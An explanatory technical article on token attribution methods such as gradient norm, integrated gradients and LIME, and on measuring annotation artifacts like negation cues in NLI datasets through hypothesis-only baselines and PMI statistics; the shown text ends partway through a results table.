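# Token attribution for finding annotation artifacts and shortcut cues in text classifiers

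## What counts as a shortcut, and how token attribution scores words

A text classifier assigns a piece of text one of a fixed set of labels. It learns from examples that people have already labelled, using whatever regularities help to predict the label. Some of these regularities have little to do with the task. For example, film reviewers sometimes write "8/10" in a review, and a sentiment classifier can learn to rely on the number and ignore most of the prose. Token attribution methods score each token of an input (a word or a piece of a word) for its contribution to one prediction. Developers hope that a cue like "8/10" will score near the top, where a person can notice it.

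Three tasks recur in the experiments. In natural language inference (NLI), the classifier takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. Given the premise "A man is playing a guitar on stage", the hypothesis "A man is making music" is an entailment, "The man is asleep" is a contradiction, and "The man is famous" is neutral. Sentiment classification labels opinions as positive or negative, so "a warm and funny film" should be labelled positive. Toxicity classification flags abusive comments such as "you are an idiot" but not harmless ones such as "thanks for fixing the date".

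A neural network represents each token as an embedding, a list of numbers that it learns in training. The LSTM and BERT are the most common networks in this literature. An LSTM reads the embeddings in order and carries a memory forward as it goes. BERT is a transformer pre-trained on large amounts of text, and it relates all the tokens of an input to one another at once.

### Artifacts, shortcuts and the word "spurious"

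An annotation artifact is a property of a dataset. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) defines it with a function that is 1 when a text has some feature, such as the word "not", and 0 otherwise. The feature is an artifact if this function correlates with the label in the training data but would not in an ideal distribution that represents the task. Because the ideal distribution is hard to sample from, the definition relies on imagining how well-trained annotators with the right expertise would label texts from the population on which the classifier will run.

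People produce such correlations without meaning to. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) models a writer who thinks of an example and, if it pairs a certain word with an unexpected label, discards it with probability r and thinks of another. If there are two labels, and each would otherwise accompany the word equally often, the expected label accompanies it with probability 1/(2 − r), which is 1/2 when r is 0 and 2/3 when r is 0.5. Collecting more data in the same way does not bring the probability back to 1/2.

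A model trained on the data may or may not learn to use the artifact. If it does, the artifact is also a shortcut. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) describes a shortcut as a decision rule that a model learned from its training data and that one would not expect to hold if the data shifted slightly. A model that generally relies on a shortcut may not use it for every text, so whether it did is a separate question for each prediction.

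An early example from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, illustrates fairly well the difference between a pattern in the data, a classifier's use of it in one prediction, and its use of it in general. They trained a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it labelled 94 per cent of the held-out messages correctly. The word "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those belonged to the atheism class. Anyone can find this pattern in the data by counting. The attribution method LIME showed that the classifier relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re" in a particular message, which is evidence about one prediction. Establishing whether the classifier relies on such words in general requires examining many predictions or running an experiment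 that edits the words. Removing the message headers did not solve the problem, because the classifier then relied on the names of frequent posters.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, complain that researchers in natural language processing often call correlations "spurious" without a clear and consistent definition, and they list several competing definitions. The strictest comes from Gardner and colleagues, who hold that in a task meant to test language understanding, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, even the one between "amazing" and positive sentiment. A competent reader knows that "amazing" can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence and would not decide on that word alone. Gardner and colleagues also grant that the definition depends on the goal, since a classifier that exploits "amazing" is useful to someone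 who only wants accurate labels on film reviews.

*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) argues that this treats two different cases as one. In a dataset whose reviewers happen to like pizza, both content words in "the pizza was amazing" correlate with positive sentiment. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the label unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" flips it. In the paper's toy grammar, a parameter α sets how strongly the dish correlates with the sentiment, and a sentence about pizza is positive with probability (1 + α)/2. At α = 0.6, 80 per cent of the pizza sentences are positive, although changing the dish never changes the sentiment of any of them. The correlation with "pizza" is less likely to hold in other datasets, since it is easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza and hard to imagine reviewers who use "amazing" as an insult.

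Negation is awkward for both views. Adding "not" to a sentence about pizza reverses its sentiment, so an intervention test counts negation as relevant. Yet the correlation between negation and the contradiction label in NLI was one of the findings that started research on artifacts. Words can also affect the label without correlating with it. If writers negated exactly half of the positive sentences and half of the negative ones, neither the negation nor the adjective would correlate with the label, but changing either would still flip it. Eisenstein concludes that spuriousness can't be meaningfully defined without domain knowledge about the task, which seems right given how the term is used in practice. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, surveyed the machine learning literature and found researchers judging correlations by four standards: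 relevance to the task, generalisation to unseen data, likeness to what a human would use, and social harm. A rating of "8/10" generalises poorly if the classifier is later used on reviews without ratings, but a human reader would certainly use it and it harms nobody. Pezeshkpour and colleagues count it as an artifact because they take the task to be inferring sentiment from free text.

The formulas below compute attribution scores from the model and the input, without reference to the task. If "pizza" and "amazing" both score 0.4 in a sentiment classifier, a person has to decide that only "pizza" is a problem. Some artifacts don't show up in a word-by-word display at all. For example, a model may predict entailment whenever the premise and hypothesis share many words. Most of the tokens contribute to this pattern, so highlighting them all would show a developer very little.

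### Four formulas

Let x₁, …, xₙ be the embeddings of the n tokens and f the model's output for one label. The gradient of f with respect to xᵢ, written ∇ᵢf, has one entry for each coordinate of xᵢ, equal to the rate at which f changes as that coordinate changes. One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all the tokens.

Gradient norm reduces each gradient to its length:

score(i) = ‖∇ᵢf‖

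The first open choice is how to measure the gradient's length. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates, and the L1 norm is the sum of their absolute values. Some researchers have instead used the mean of the coordinates, which is not a length because positive and negative coordinates cancel. For a gradient of (3, −3), the L2 norm is about 4.2, the L1 norm is 6 and the mean is 0. In tests by Bastings and colleagues, this choice made the difference between a good method and a poor one on BERT. A norm is never negative, so a word that counts strongly against the predicted label scores as high as one that counts equally strongly for it.

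Gradient times input keeps the direction by taking the dot product with the embedding:

score(i) = ∇ᵢf · xᵢ

With the same gradient of (3, −3), a token with embedding (1, −1) scores 6, one with (−1, 1) scores −6, and one with (1, 1) scores 0. The formula extends the old practice of multiplying each coefficient in a linear model by its feature's value to see what drove a prediction.

In both methods, f can be either the logit, which is the raw output of the last layer, or the probability that a sigmoid computes from it. Bastings and colleagues mention the argument that the probability is preferable because it carries information on how important a token is for one class relative to the other. With two classes and one sigmoid, the choice doesn't affect how either method ranks tokens, because the gradient of the probability p is the gradient of the logit times p(1 − p), and that factor is the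 same for every token in the text. At p = 0.99, scores computed from the probability are about a hundred times smaller than those computed from the logit. With the three classes of NLI, the gradient of one label's probability also depends on the gradients of the other two logits, so the choice can change the ranking.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, compares the input with a baseline b that stands for the absence of information. The method moves in a straight line from b to x in m equal steps, computes the gradient at each step, averages the m gradients and multiplies by the distance travelled:

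score(i) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · (1/m) Σ ∇ᵢf(b + (k/m)(x − b)), summed over k = 1, …, m

For text, the product is again a dot product. As m grows, the sum of all the token scores approaches f(x) − f(b), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. They found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5 per cent of that difference, and they advise developers to check the sum and add steps if it is off. The choice between logit and probability does matter here, because p(1 − p) varies along the path and so weights the gradients differently at different steps.

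The baseline is harder to choose. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a vector of zeros for text. It corresponds to no actual word, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so the zero vector represents a word with no importance at all. Others use the average embedding, the placeholder for unknown words, the padding token, or the mask token from BERT's pre-training. Each option slightly changes what a score means, because the score measures a word's contribution relative to that way of representing its absence.

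LIME needs no gradients and treats the classifier as a black box. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, set out what the standard software does with a text of d distinct words:

1. It draws a number s between 1 and d at random, picks s of the words at random and removes every occurrence of them.
2. It repeats this to get 5,000 altered copies, and records the classifier's probability for each.
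3. It gives each copy a weight according to how close the copy is to the original text.
4. It fits a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from which words are present, and returns the coefficients as scores.

In symbols, LIME chooses coefficients w that minimise

Σ π(z) (f(z) − w₀ − w·z)² + λ‖w‖²

where z is a list of ones and zeros for the words that are present and absent, f(z) is the probability for that copy and w₀ is a constant. The last term discourages large coefficients, but with thousands of copies and a few dozen words it has almost no effect. The weight π(z) depends only on the share of words removed. At the default setting a copy that has lost half its distinct words weighs about 0.5, and one that has lost all of them about 0.0003. In the original version of the method, Ribeiro and colleagues also cap the explanation at K words, choose those first and fit coefficients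 for them alone.

LIME leaves more choices open. The user can remove a word by deleting it or by replacing it, usually with the unknown-word placeholder or BERT's mask token, in which case the score measures the word's effect relative to the replacement. The number of copies of the text affects how noisy the coefficients are; Bastings and colleagues tried 100, 1,000 and 3,000. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to set the width of the weighting function, which the software calls the bandwidth. In one of their examples, the word "came" gets a negative score at a small bandwidth and a positive one at the default. The standard software removes all occurrences of a word together, so it gives "good" one score however often it appears, while the gradient methods score each occurrence separately.

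The four methods can therefore disagree about the same model and the same sentence. Bastings and colleagues show a film review in which gradient norm gives the token "eastwood" the highest score, gradient times input and LIME both give it the lowest, and integrated gradients gives it a middling one. A developer who suspected that the classifier relied on actors' names could not tell whether this example supported the suspicion. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) examines a sentence in which every method tested marks "questionable" as highly significant, but only LIME and gradient times input show that it counts towards a negative verdict.

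Lopardo and colleagues also tested attention weights, which many researchers have used as token scores. These weights set how much of each token a transformer mixes into its representation of the text, but later layers can cancel that contribution. For a transformer with a single layer, Lopardo and colleagues derive exact expressions for the gradients and approximate ones for LIME, and in both the attention weight is multiplied by the effect of the final layer. A token can therefore have high attention and no influence on the output. The derivation does not automatically carry over to deeper networks, but it does make raw attention a poor first choice for scoring tokens.

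### Two toy models

Small functions show where the formulas differ. The first is f = x₁·x₂, where each x is 1 if a certain word is present and 0 if it is absent. The output is 1 only when both words are present, much as "3" signals a bad review only when it appears with "out of 10".

At the input (1, 1), the gradient with respect to x₁ is x₂, which is 1, and the gradient with respect to x₂ is also 1. Gradient times input therefore gives each word a score of 1. The scores add up to twice the output because each word gets full credit for an output that would be 0 without it. Integrated gradients from the baseline (0, 0) follows the points (t, t) as t runs from 0 to 1. The gradient with respect to x₁ is t, which averages 0.5 over the path. Multiplying by the distance of 1 gives each word a score of 0.5, so the scores sum to 1, as completeness requires. With a finite number of steps, each score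 is slightly high, at 0.525 for 20 steps and about 0.502 for 300.

We can now fit a line as LIME does, but without weights and with each word masked by an independent coin flip. The four possible masks occur equally often and give the outputs 0, 0, 0 and 1. The best-fitting line is −0.25 + 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, so each word scores 0.5 again. The line describes the model poorly, because no straight line can match an output that is 1 only when both words are present. For a text with only one of the two words, it predicts 0.25, where the true output is 0.

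LIME's actual sampling differs from coin flips, but for a long text and a wide bandwidth, Mardaoui and Garreau's approximations give the same scores, about 0.5 for each of the two words and about 0 for the rest. If the model requires three words together, these approximations give each word about 0.3 and integrated gradients gives each a third, while gradient times input still gives each 1. Some methods therefore divide the credit for a multi-word cue among its words, which can hide the cue. If we add a third word with a modest effect of its own to the first toy model, so that f = x₁·x₂ + 0.6x₃, gradient times input gives 1, 1 and 0.6, ranking the pair first. Integrated gradients gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, ranking the third word first, even though deleting it would lower the output less than deleting either word of the pair.

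The second toy model, from Sundararajan and colleagues, favours integrated gradients. It has one input, f = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient norm and gradient times input both give 0, although the output would fall from 1 to 0 if x fell to 0. On the path from a baseline of 0 to x = 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. Integrated gradients multiplies the average slope, 0.5, by the distance, 2, to give a score of 1, which equals the change in the output. The two simpler methods can therefore rank a strong cue whose effect has levelled off below weaker words that still have some slope. Whether integrated gradients avoids this problem depends on the baseline. If it starts from x = 1, where the output has already reached its maximum, it also gives 0.

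### Counting hits

One can check the scores of a toy model by hand, but Sundararajan and colleagues point out that with a real network it is hard to tell whether the attribution method or the model is at fault. If LIME ranks "eastwood" at the bottom, LIME may be wrong, or the classifier may not rely on that word. To resolve this ambiguity, researchers insert artificial words that determine the label into the training data. Once they verify that the trained model relies on these words, they know which tokens should rank first. In other cases, they use cues that others have already documented, such as film ratings.

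Bastings and colleagues use two measures. Precision at k is the share of the k highest-scored tokens that belong to the known shortcut, where k is the number of tokens in the shortcut, averaged over the test examples. Mean rank is the average number of tokens one has to read from the top of the list to find all the shortcut tokens. If a method ranks the tokens of a two-token shortcut first and fifth, precision at 2 is 0.5, because one of the top two tokens is correct, and the rank is 5. If the second token were ranked nineteenth instead, precision would still be 0.5, but the rank would be 19, which is much worse for someone reading the list.

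Pezeshkpour and colleagues use Hits at 5, the share of test examples in which a shortcut token is among the five highest-scored tokens. Both rankings just described count as full hits. For film ratings, any number from 1 to 10 in the top five counts, so the measure probably includes a few numbers that are not ratings.

These figures mean little unless they are compared with those for a random ordering, which depend on the length of the text. Sentences in SST2, a common sentiment dataset, average 20 tokens. A random ordering of a text that long gives the following values.

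| Measure | One shortcut token | Two shortcut tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Precision at k | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Mean rank | 10.5 | 14 |
| Hits at 5 | 25% | 45% |

The 45 per cent is one minus the probability that all five top places go to the other 18 tokens. A chance hit is much less likely in longer texts. In a review of 200 tokens with one shortcut token, a random ordering scores 2.5 per cent on Hits at 5. Pezeshkpour and colleagues' random baseline scored 1.7 per cent on the film reviews they used.

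## Negation words in NLI: what hypothesis-only classifiers and word counts show

The best-documented artifacts in NLI come from two datasets whose hypotheses crowd workers wrote to fit assigned labels. For SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, each worker saw a caption from the photo website Flickr and wrote three new sentences: one definitely true given the caption, one that might be true, and one definitely not true. This produced about 570,000 labelled pairs. MultiNLI added about 425,000 more, with premises from fiction, letters, telephone speech and a report on the 9/11 attacks.

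Workers who have to write many hypotheses have good reason to reuse a formula. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) reconstructed several of these formulas in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. For an entailment, workers replaced a specific word with a general one ("dog" with "animal") or dropped details of number and gender. For a neutral hypothesis, they added a plausible purpose, such as saying that a woman selling bamboo sticks did so "to help provide for her family". For a contradiction, they negated the caption or wrote that the people in it were asleep, which rules out almost any activity.

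The instructions may have encouraged this. Their worked example paired the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" with "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". "Animal" and "outdoors" were among the words most typical of entailment, and purpose clauses were typical of neutral hypotheses. Gururangan and colleagues did not test whether workers given a different example would use different words, so priming is only a plausible guess.

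### Accuracy without the premise

A hypothesis-only classifier is trained on hypotheses and their labels, without the premises. If hypotheses contained no information about their labels, it could do no better than always guessing the most common label. Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and word pairs. It labelled 67.0 per cent of SNLI's test hypotheses correctly, where the most common label accounts for 34.3 per cent. On MultiNLI, it reached 53.9 per cent for genres that also occur in the training data and 52.3 per cent for new genres, where the most common label accounts for 35.4 and 35.2 per cent respectively.

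At about the same time, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained an LSTM-based classifier on the hypotheses of ten datasets, most of which were built without asking people to write hypotheses.

| Dataset | Source of the hypotheses | Hypothesis-only accuracy (%) | Majority rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Crowd workers | 69.0 | 34.3 |
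| MultiNLI (development set) | Crowd workers | 55.5 | 35.5 |
| SPR | Templates such as "X was sentient" | 86.6 | 65.4 |
| SciTail | Science questions with their answers | 66.6 | 60.0 |
| JOCI | Automatic generation | 62.6 | 57.3 |
| FN+ | Premises with one word swapped | 61.1 | 57.5 |
| ADD-1 | Premises with an adjective added or removed | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| SICK | Rule-based rewriting of sentences | 56.9 | 56.9 |
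| DPR | Premises with a pronoun filled in | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| MPE | Simplified photo captions | 42.4 | 42.4 |

The classifier beat the majority rate on six of the ten datasets. Its lead was largest on SNLI, at about 35 points, followed by SPR at 21 and MultiNLI at 20. The reasons differ between datasets. In FN+, swapping words often produced ungrammatical sentences such as "That is the way the system creations", which were usually labelled "not entailed". Of 50 hypotheses the classifier correctly labelled entailed, 88 per cent were grammatical, compared with 20 per cent of 50 it correctly labelled not entailed. In SPR, the classifier could tell without a premise that "Experts were sentient" is true and "The campaign was sentient" is false. Poliak and colleagues treat this as a different kind of bias, because knowing that experts are sentient is arguably part of understanding language.

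A hypothesis-only classifier can score at the majority rate even on a dataset that contains artifacts. On SICK, the classifier gave every hypothesis the same label, yet Gururangan and colleagues cite earlier work in which negation strongly predicted the label. SICK has only about 10,000 examples, so the classifier may not have learned the pattern.

Hypothesis-only accuracy on a single dataset also depends on the classifier. For SNLI, *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) quotes 57.7 per cent. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, got 61.6 per cent from ELECTRA-Small, a compact transformer that reached 89.4 per cent when given both sentences. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, got 72 per cent from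 BERT with about a quarter of SNLI's training pairs. Each figure is a lower bound on how much the hypotheses reveal about the labels, because a classifier can miss cues that are in the data.

Proebsting and Poliak mainly studied hypotheses written by language models. They gave SNLI's instructions to three models from 2023, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, and had each write hypotheses for a third of the training premises. Hypothesis-only BERT classifiers scored between 86 and 96 per cent on the new datasets. A classifier trained on the human-written hypotheses scored 88 per cent on GPT-4's, higher than on human ones, so GPT-4's hypotheses probably contain some of the same patterns, more consistently. The comparison is a little unfair to the models because SNLI's workers could ask questions and had a list of tips telling them not to reuse the same sentence, whereas each model wrote every set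 of hypotheses afresh from one prompt.

### Which words give the label away

None of these accuracies identifies a cue. For that, Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were independent:

PMI(w, l) = log [p(w, l) / (p(w) p(l))] = log [p(l | w) / p(l)]

It is zero when the word gives no information about the label. With three equally common labels and base-2 logarithms, its maximum is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, which it reaches when the word occurs with only one label.

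A word that occurs once in the whole dataset reaches that maximum automatically, so raw PMI puts rare words at the top of the list by chance. To reduce this effect, Gururangan and colleagues used add-100 smoothing, which adds 100 to each word's count under every label. A word that occurs ten times, always in contradictions, then has counts of 110, 100 and 100, and its PMI falls from 1.58 to 0.09 bits. A word that occurs 2,000 times, always in contradictions, still has a PMI of 1.45 bits.

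The smoothed word lists match the recipes. The entailment lists include "animal", "instrument", "outdoors" and the "least" of "at least". The neutral lists include modifiers and superlatives such as "tall", "sad", "first" and "favorite", along with "because". The contradiction lists contain "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing", but also "sleeping" and "cat". "Cat" is probably there because so many of the captions describe dogs. Even the top contradiction words are uncommon. The most frequent word in each dataset's top five appears in 3.2 per cent of contradictions in SNLI and 7.6 per cent in MultiNLI.

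The length of a hypothesis also helps give away its label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has 9 tokens, while 60 per cent of entailed ones have 7 or fewer. About half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral, and about half of those with 5 or fewer are entailments. Workers seem to have written many entailments by deleting words from the caption.

Román Jaimes extended the counts to pairs of adjacent words, scoring each pair by PMI multiplied by the logarithm of the number of times it occurs with the label. "Nobody is" ranks first for contradiction. It occurs 1,784 times in SNLI's training data, essentially always in contradictions. "Is sleeping" occurs 3,737 times, 86 per cent of them in contradictions, and "at home" occurs 1,848 times, 93 per cent of them in contradictions. Only five of the top fifteen pairs contain a negation, and the others are mostly about sleep, cats,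 television and being at home.

### How much negation explains

Negation is the usual example of an artifact in NLI. In *Analyzing machine-learned representations*, Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2019) collected every SNLI pair that contains "no", "not" or "n't". Of these, 58.4 per cent are contradictions and 20.0 per cent are entailments, which leaves 21.6 per cent neutral. Since a third of all pairs are contradictions, the PMI between negation and contradiction is log₂(0.584/0.333), or about 0.81 bits, roughly half the maximum.

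Only 3.3 per cent of contradictions and 1.1 per cent of entailments contain a negation. Contradictions are a third of all pairs, so contradictions with a negation are 1.1 per cent of all pairs. Since 58.4 per cent of the pairs with a negation are contradictions, about 1.9 per cent of all pairs contain a negation.

A rule that predicts "contradiction" for pairs containing a negation and "entailment" for all others would be right on 34.1 per cent of pairs: the 1.1 per cent that are contradictions with a negation and the 33.0 per cent that are entailments without one. Always predicting "entailment" would give 33.3 per cent. The cue therefore adds about 0.7 percentage points, while fastText's lead over the majority rate is nearly 33 points. Even if every negated pair were a contradiction, the rule would only reach 35.2 per cent.

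These counts somewhat understate the cue, though correcting them would not change the order of magnitude. They leave out "nobody", which would add about one per cent of the contradictions. They also seem to include negations in the premise, which don't help predict the label because workers wrote one hypothesis of each kind for every premise. Poliak and colleagues found that 84 per cent of the occurrences of "no" in the hypotheses of SNLI's development set were in contradictions.

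Hypothesis-only accuracy on SNLI comes from many cues that each apply to few examples, rather than from a single word or a short list of words. Román Jaimes's fifteen pairs for contradiction occur about 19,400 times, so they cover at most 3.5 per cent of the training data. Proebsting and Poliak trained naive Bayes classifiers, which add up the evidence from each word separately, on restricted vocabularies. The SNLI classifier barely beat the majority rate with the ten most informative words, but reached 64 per cent with the full vocabulary.

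For the language models' hypotheses, by contrast, ten words were enough for more than 60 per cent accuracy on each of the three datasets. In GPT-4's training hypotheses, "swimming" occurs 16,281 times, 92 per cent of them in contradictions, so it appears in about a third of all contradictions. The rule above, with "swimming" in place of negation, would score roughly 44 per cent.

### Testing every word for significance

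PMI has the opposite weakness too. Because SNLI's labels are balanced, it ranks words purely by p(l | w), so it puts very common words with a slight lean towards one label near the bottom. Gardner and colleagues, whose position is that no single word should carry information about the label, wanted a test that takes both frequency and lean into account. For a word that occurs n times, with a share p̂ of the occurrences under a given label, they compute

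z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where p₀ is the share one would expect with no bias, 1/3 for SNLI. The denominator is the standard deviation of p̂ under that assumption, so z is the number of standard deviations by which the word departs from it. SNLI has about 28,000 distinct words, and testing them all at the usual threshold would flag hundreds by luck. Gardner and colleagues therefore divide their significance level of 0.01 by 28,000, which puts the bar at a z of about 5.

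The table compares the measures on two features from the counts above, on an invented rare word, and on the pair "man is", which Román Jaimes also counted.

| Feature | Occurrences | Share in contradictions | PMI (bits) | Smoothed PMI (bits) | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented rare word | 10 | 1.00 | 1.58 | 0.09 | 4.5 |
| "nobody is" | 1,784 | 1.00 | 1.58 | 1.44 | 60 |
| "no", "not" or "n't" | about 10,400 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 54 |
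| "man is" | 56,721 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 13 |

The rare word falls below the threshold, although its raw PMI is the maximum possible. "Man is" far exceeds the threshold with a PMI close to zero. Gardner and colleagues found very many words like this in SNLI. The words "for" and "to" have the highest z for neutral, and "there" has the highest for entailment.

Whether "there" is an artifact depends on the disputed meaning of "spurious". By Gardner and colleagues' definition, it is one. Eisenstein replies that perfect balance for every word requires a coincidence even in his toy grammar, and would be extremely rare in real language. The z statistic also grows with the square root of n, so more words with the same slight imbalance across labels will reach significance in a larger dataset. Significance shows that a correlation is real, but not that it will mislead anyone.

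*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) proposes dividing the flagged words into two kinds. Some have no bearing on the label, so a model should ignore them. Others help determine the label but aren't enough on their own, and a model that ignored them would make mistakes. Negation is of the second kind, and it is an artifact because of the size of its correlation with the label. According to the survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), negation correlates with contradiction in crowdsourced NLI data but not in text written under more natural conditions. The survey cites Gururangan and Poliak for this, though both counted words only in NLI datasets. The nearest evidence in either paper is Poliak and colleagues' finding that word counts are much flatter in MPE, whose hypotheses come from existing captions.

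### From leaked labels to a model's behaviour

All the numbers so far describe datasets. A model given both sentences could learn the cues in the hypotheses, learn to compare the sentences, or do some of each. It can get an example right by reading the premise even when a cue in the hypothesis would also have given the answer. Román Jaimes therefore isn't justified in arguing that any accuracy between 33.3 and 61.6 per cent probably relies on spurious correlations.

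Gururangan and colleagues tried to separate these by splitting the test set into Easy examples, which fastText got right without the premise, and Hard ones, which it got wrong. Three leading NLI models of the time scored 92 to 93 per cent on SNLI's Easy examples and 69 to 73 per cent on the Hard ones. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the models rely heavily on artifacts. The gap suggests this, but Hard examples may also be harder for other reasons, such as ambiguity. A model that copied fastText's answers would score zero on the Hard examples, so 70 per cent means the models were getting a lot from the premise.

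Editing the premise tests more directly whether a model ignores it. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) took 300 SNLI examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based model had labelled correctly. They kept each hypothesis and rewrote the premise so that the right label changed. For example, the label for the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" changed from contradiction to entailment when they rewrote the premise to put the girl in the Sahara instead of a green field. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, had never trained on such edits but labelled about 73 per cent of them correctly on average. A word-based model given both sentences got 16 per cent right. RoBERTa did worst on neutral examples that had become entailments, with 42 per cent right. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a strong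 hypothesis-only score is a warning that a model might ignore the premise, but does not prove that it does.

Other results are less reassuring. Román Jaimes had a language model rewrite the premises in examples containing his top word pairs, and had other language models check the new labels. ELECTRA-Small was right on 81.6 per cent of the individual examples, but it got both the original and the rewritten version right for only 63.5 per cent of the 468 hypotheses. It therefore got exactly one version right for about 36 per cent of them and almost never missed both, as one would expect from a model that often gives the same answer when the premise changes. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covers more tasks and datasets than Srikanth and Rudinger and finds that models trained on full inputs may still rely on part of the input, depending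 on the task and the data.

To test negation, Dasgupta and colleagues built sentence pairs from comparisons. "The woman is more cheerful than the man" contradicts "The woman is not more cheerful than the man" but entails "The man is not more cheerful than the woman". The two hypotheses contain the same words, so only word order determines the correct label. InferSent, an LSTM-based model that scored 85 per cent on SNLI, labelled most of these pairs contradictions and got 45 per cent right, below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. After the researchers added similar comparisons to its training data, it classified nearly all of them correctly and did as well on SNLI as before. The original failure therefore came from the training data, not from an inability to represent word order.

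Gardner and colleagues tested the less conspicuous words by giving a model trained on SNLI one word at a time in an otherwise empty input. The 50 words with the highest z for a label raised the model's probability for that label by 8 to 15 percentage points more than the 50 with the lowest. The researchers concede that such inputs are very unnatural and that the model may treat the same words differently in a sentence.

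### What a comparison with token attribution would need

Hypothesis-only accuracy and an attribution hit rate are both percentages of test examples, but they are not directly comparable. The 67.0 per cent on SNLI is the share of hypotheses whose label a separate classifier can guess. It does not identify particular words or involve the NLI model that a developer wants to examine. Hits at 5 is calculated for a word that researchers already know to be a shortcut, and it concerns the predictions of the model being examined.

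If a model relies on negation whenever it occurs, and an attribution method always ranks the negation first, the method scores 100 per cent on Hits at 5 over the 1.9 per cent of pairs that contain a negation, even though the cue adds only 0.7 points of accuracy. Hypothesis length can improve a hypothesis-only classifier's accuracy, but an attribution method cannot score a hit on it because length is not a token. Hits at 5 and accuracy also have different chance levels. SNLI's hypotheses average about 8 tokens, so if a method ranks only the hypothesis tokens and one of them is the shortcut, a random ordering scores about 62 per cent on Hits at 5, which is close to fastText's accuracy only by coincidence.

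A fair comparison would test every method on the same task, such as placing the cue behind a model's mistakes among the first ten words that a developer reads. It would use a model that researchers have shown, by editing the inputs, to rely on the cue. One can easily include PMI by ranking the words of a test example by their PMI with the predicted label and counting hits as for any attribution method. Pezeshkpour and colleagues report a hit rate for PMI on film ratings, and work on toxicity data also compares PMI with attribution. A hypothesis-only classifier outputs labels, so one would first have to extract words from it, for example by running token attribution on it.

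Which method does best could easily depend on the choice of cues. Word counts should do well on a cue like "swimming" in GPT-4's hypotheses, but badly on one that spans both sentences, such as a word in the premise whose opposite appears in the hypothesis. Dasgupta and colleagues found such pairs of opposites in 12.2 per cent of SNLI's contradictions, nearly four times as many as contain a negation. Neither a hypothesis-only classifier nor a list of single words can detect these pairs.

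## From token scores to lists of suspect words

A single highlighted "not" can't show whether an NLI model predicts "contradiction" whenever the word occurs or has compared the negated hypothesis with the premise. Several research groups have therefore computed attribution scores over a whole corpus and collected the words that repeatedly score highest.

Such a list still mixes shortcuts with words that ought to matter. A sentiment classifier's list may contain both "terrific" and "Spielberg", and the scores alone do not show which is the shortcut. Most of the effort in these studies goes into sorting the list, which requires an outside standard for what counts as spurious.

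### Attribution scores and word statistics together

Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, checked attribution scores against label statistics. They trained BERT on MultiNLI and on FEVER, a dataset in which the classifier decides whether a piece of evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is not enough to tell. The procedure has four steps:

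1. For each label, rank all words by local mutual information (LMI), which is PMI multiplied by the probability that the word and the label occur together.
2. Call the top 5 per cent of the ranked words the head.
3. Compute integrated gradients for every training example, with a baseline of zeros and 50 steps, and take the L2 norm to get one score per word.
4. Count how often the highest-scored word belongs to the head, and how often at least one of the top two or top three does.

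In symbols, the ranking uses

LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) · log [p(l | w) / p(l)]

which favours words that are common as well as skewed towards a label. Multiplying a feature's occurrences in SNLI's contradictions by its PMI gives a number proportional to its LMI. This number is about 2,800 for "nobody is", about 2,200 for "man is", and 16 for an invented word that occurs ten times, always in contradictions. "Man is" hardly leans towards contradiction at all, but it is so common that it ranks close to "nobody is". The heads that Du and colleagues obtained accordingly consist largely of function words, punctuation and numbers, along with "not", "no" and "never".

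| Dataset | Highest-scored word in head | Any of top two | Any of top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 25.3% | 51.3% | 66.0% |
| FEVER | 10.8% | 26.9% | 31.4% |

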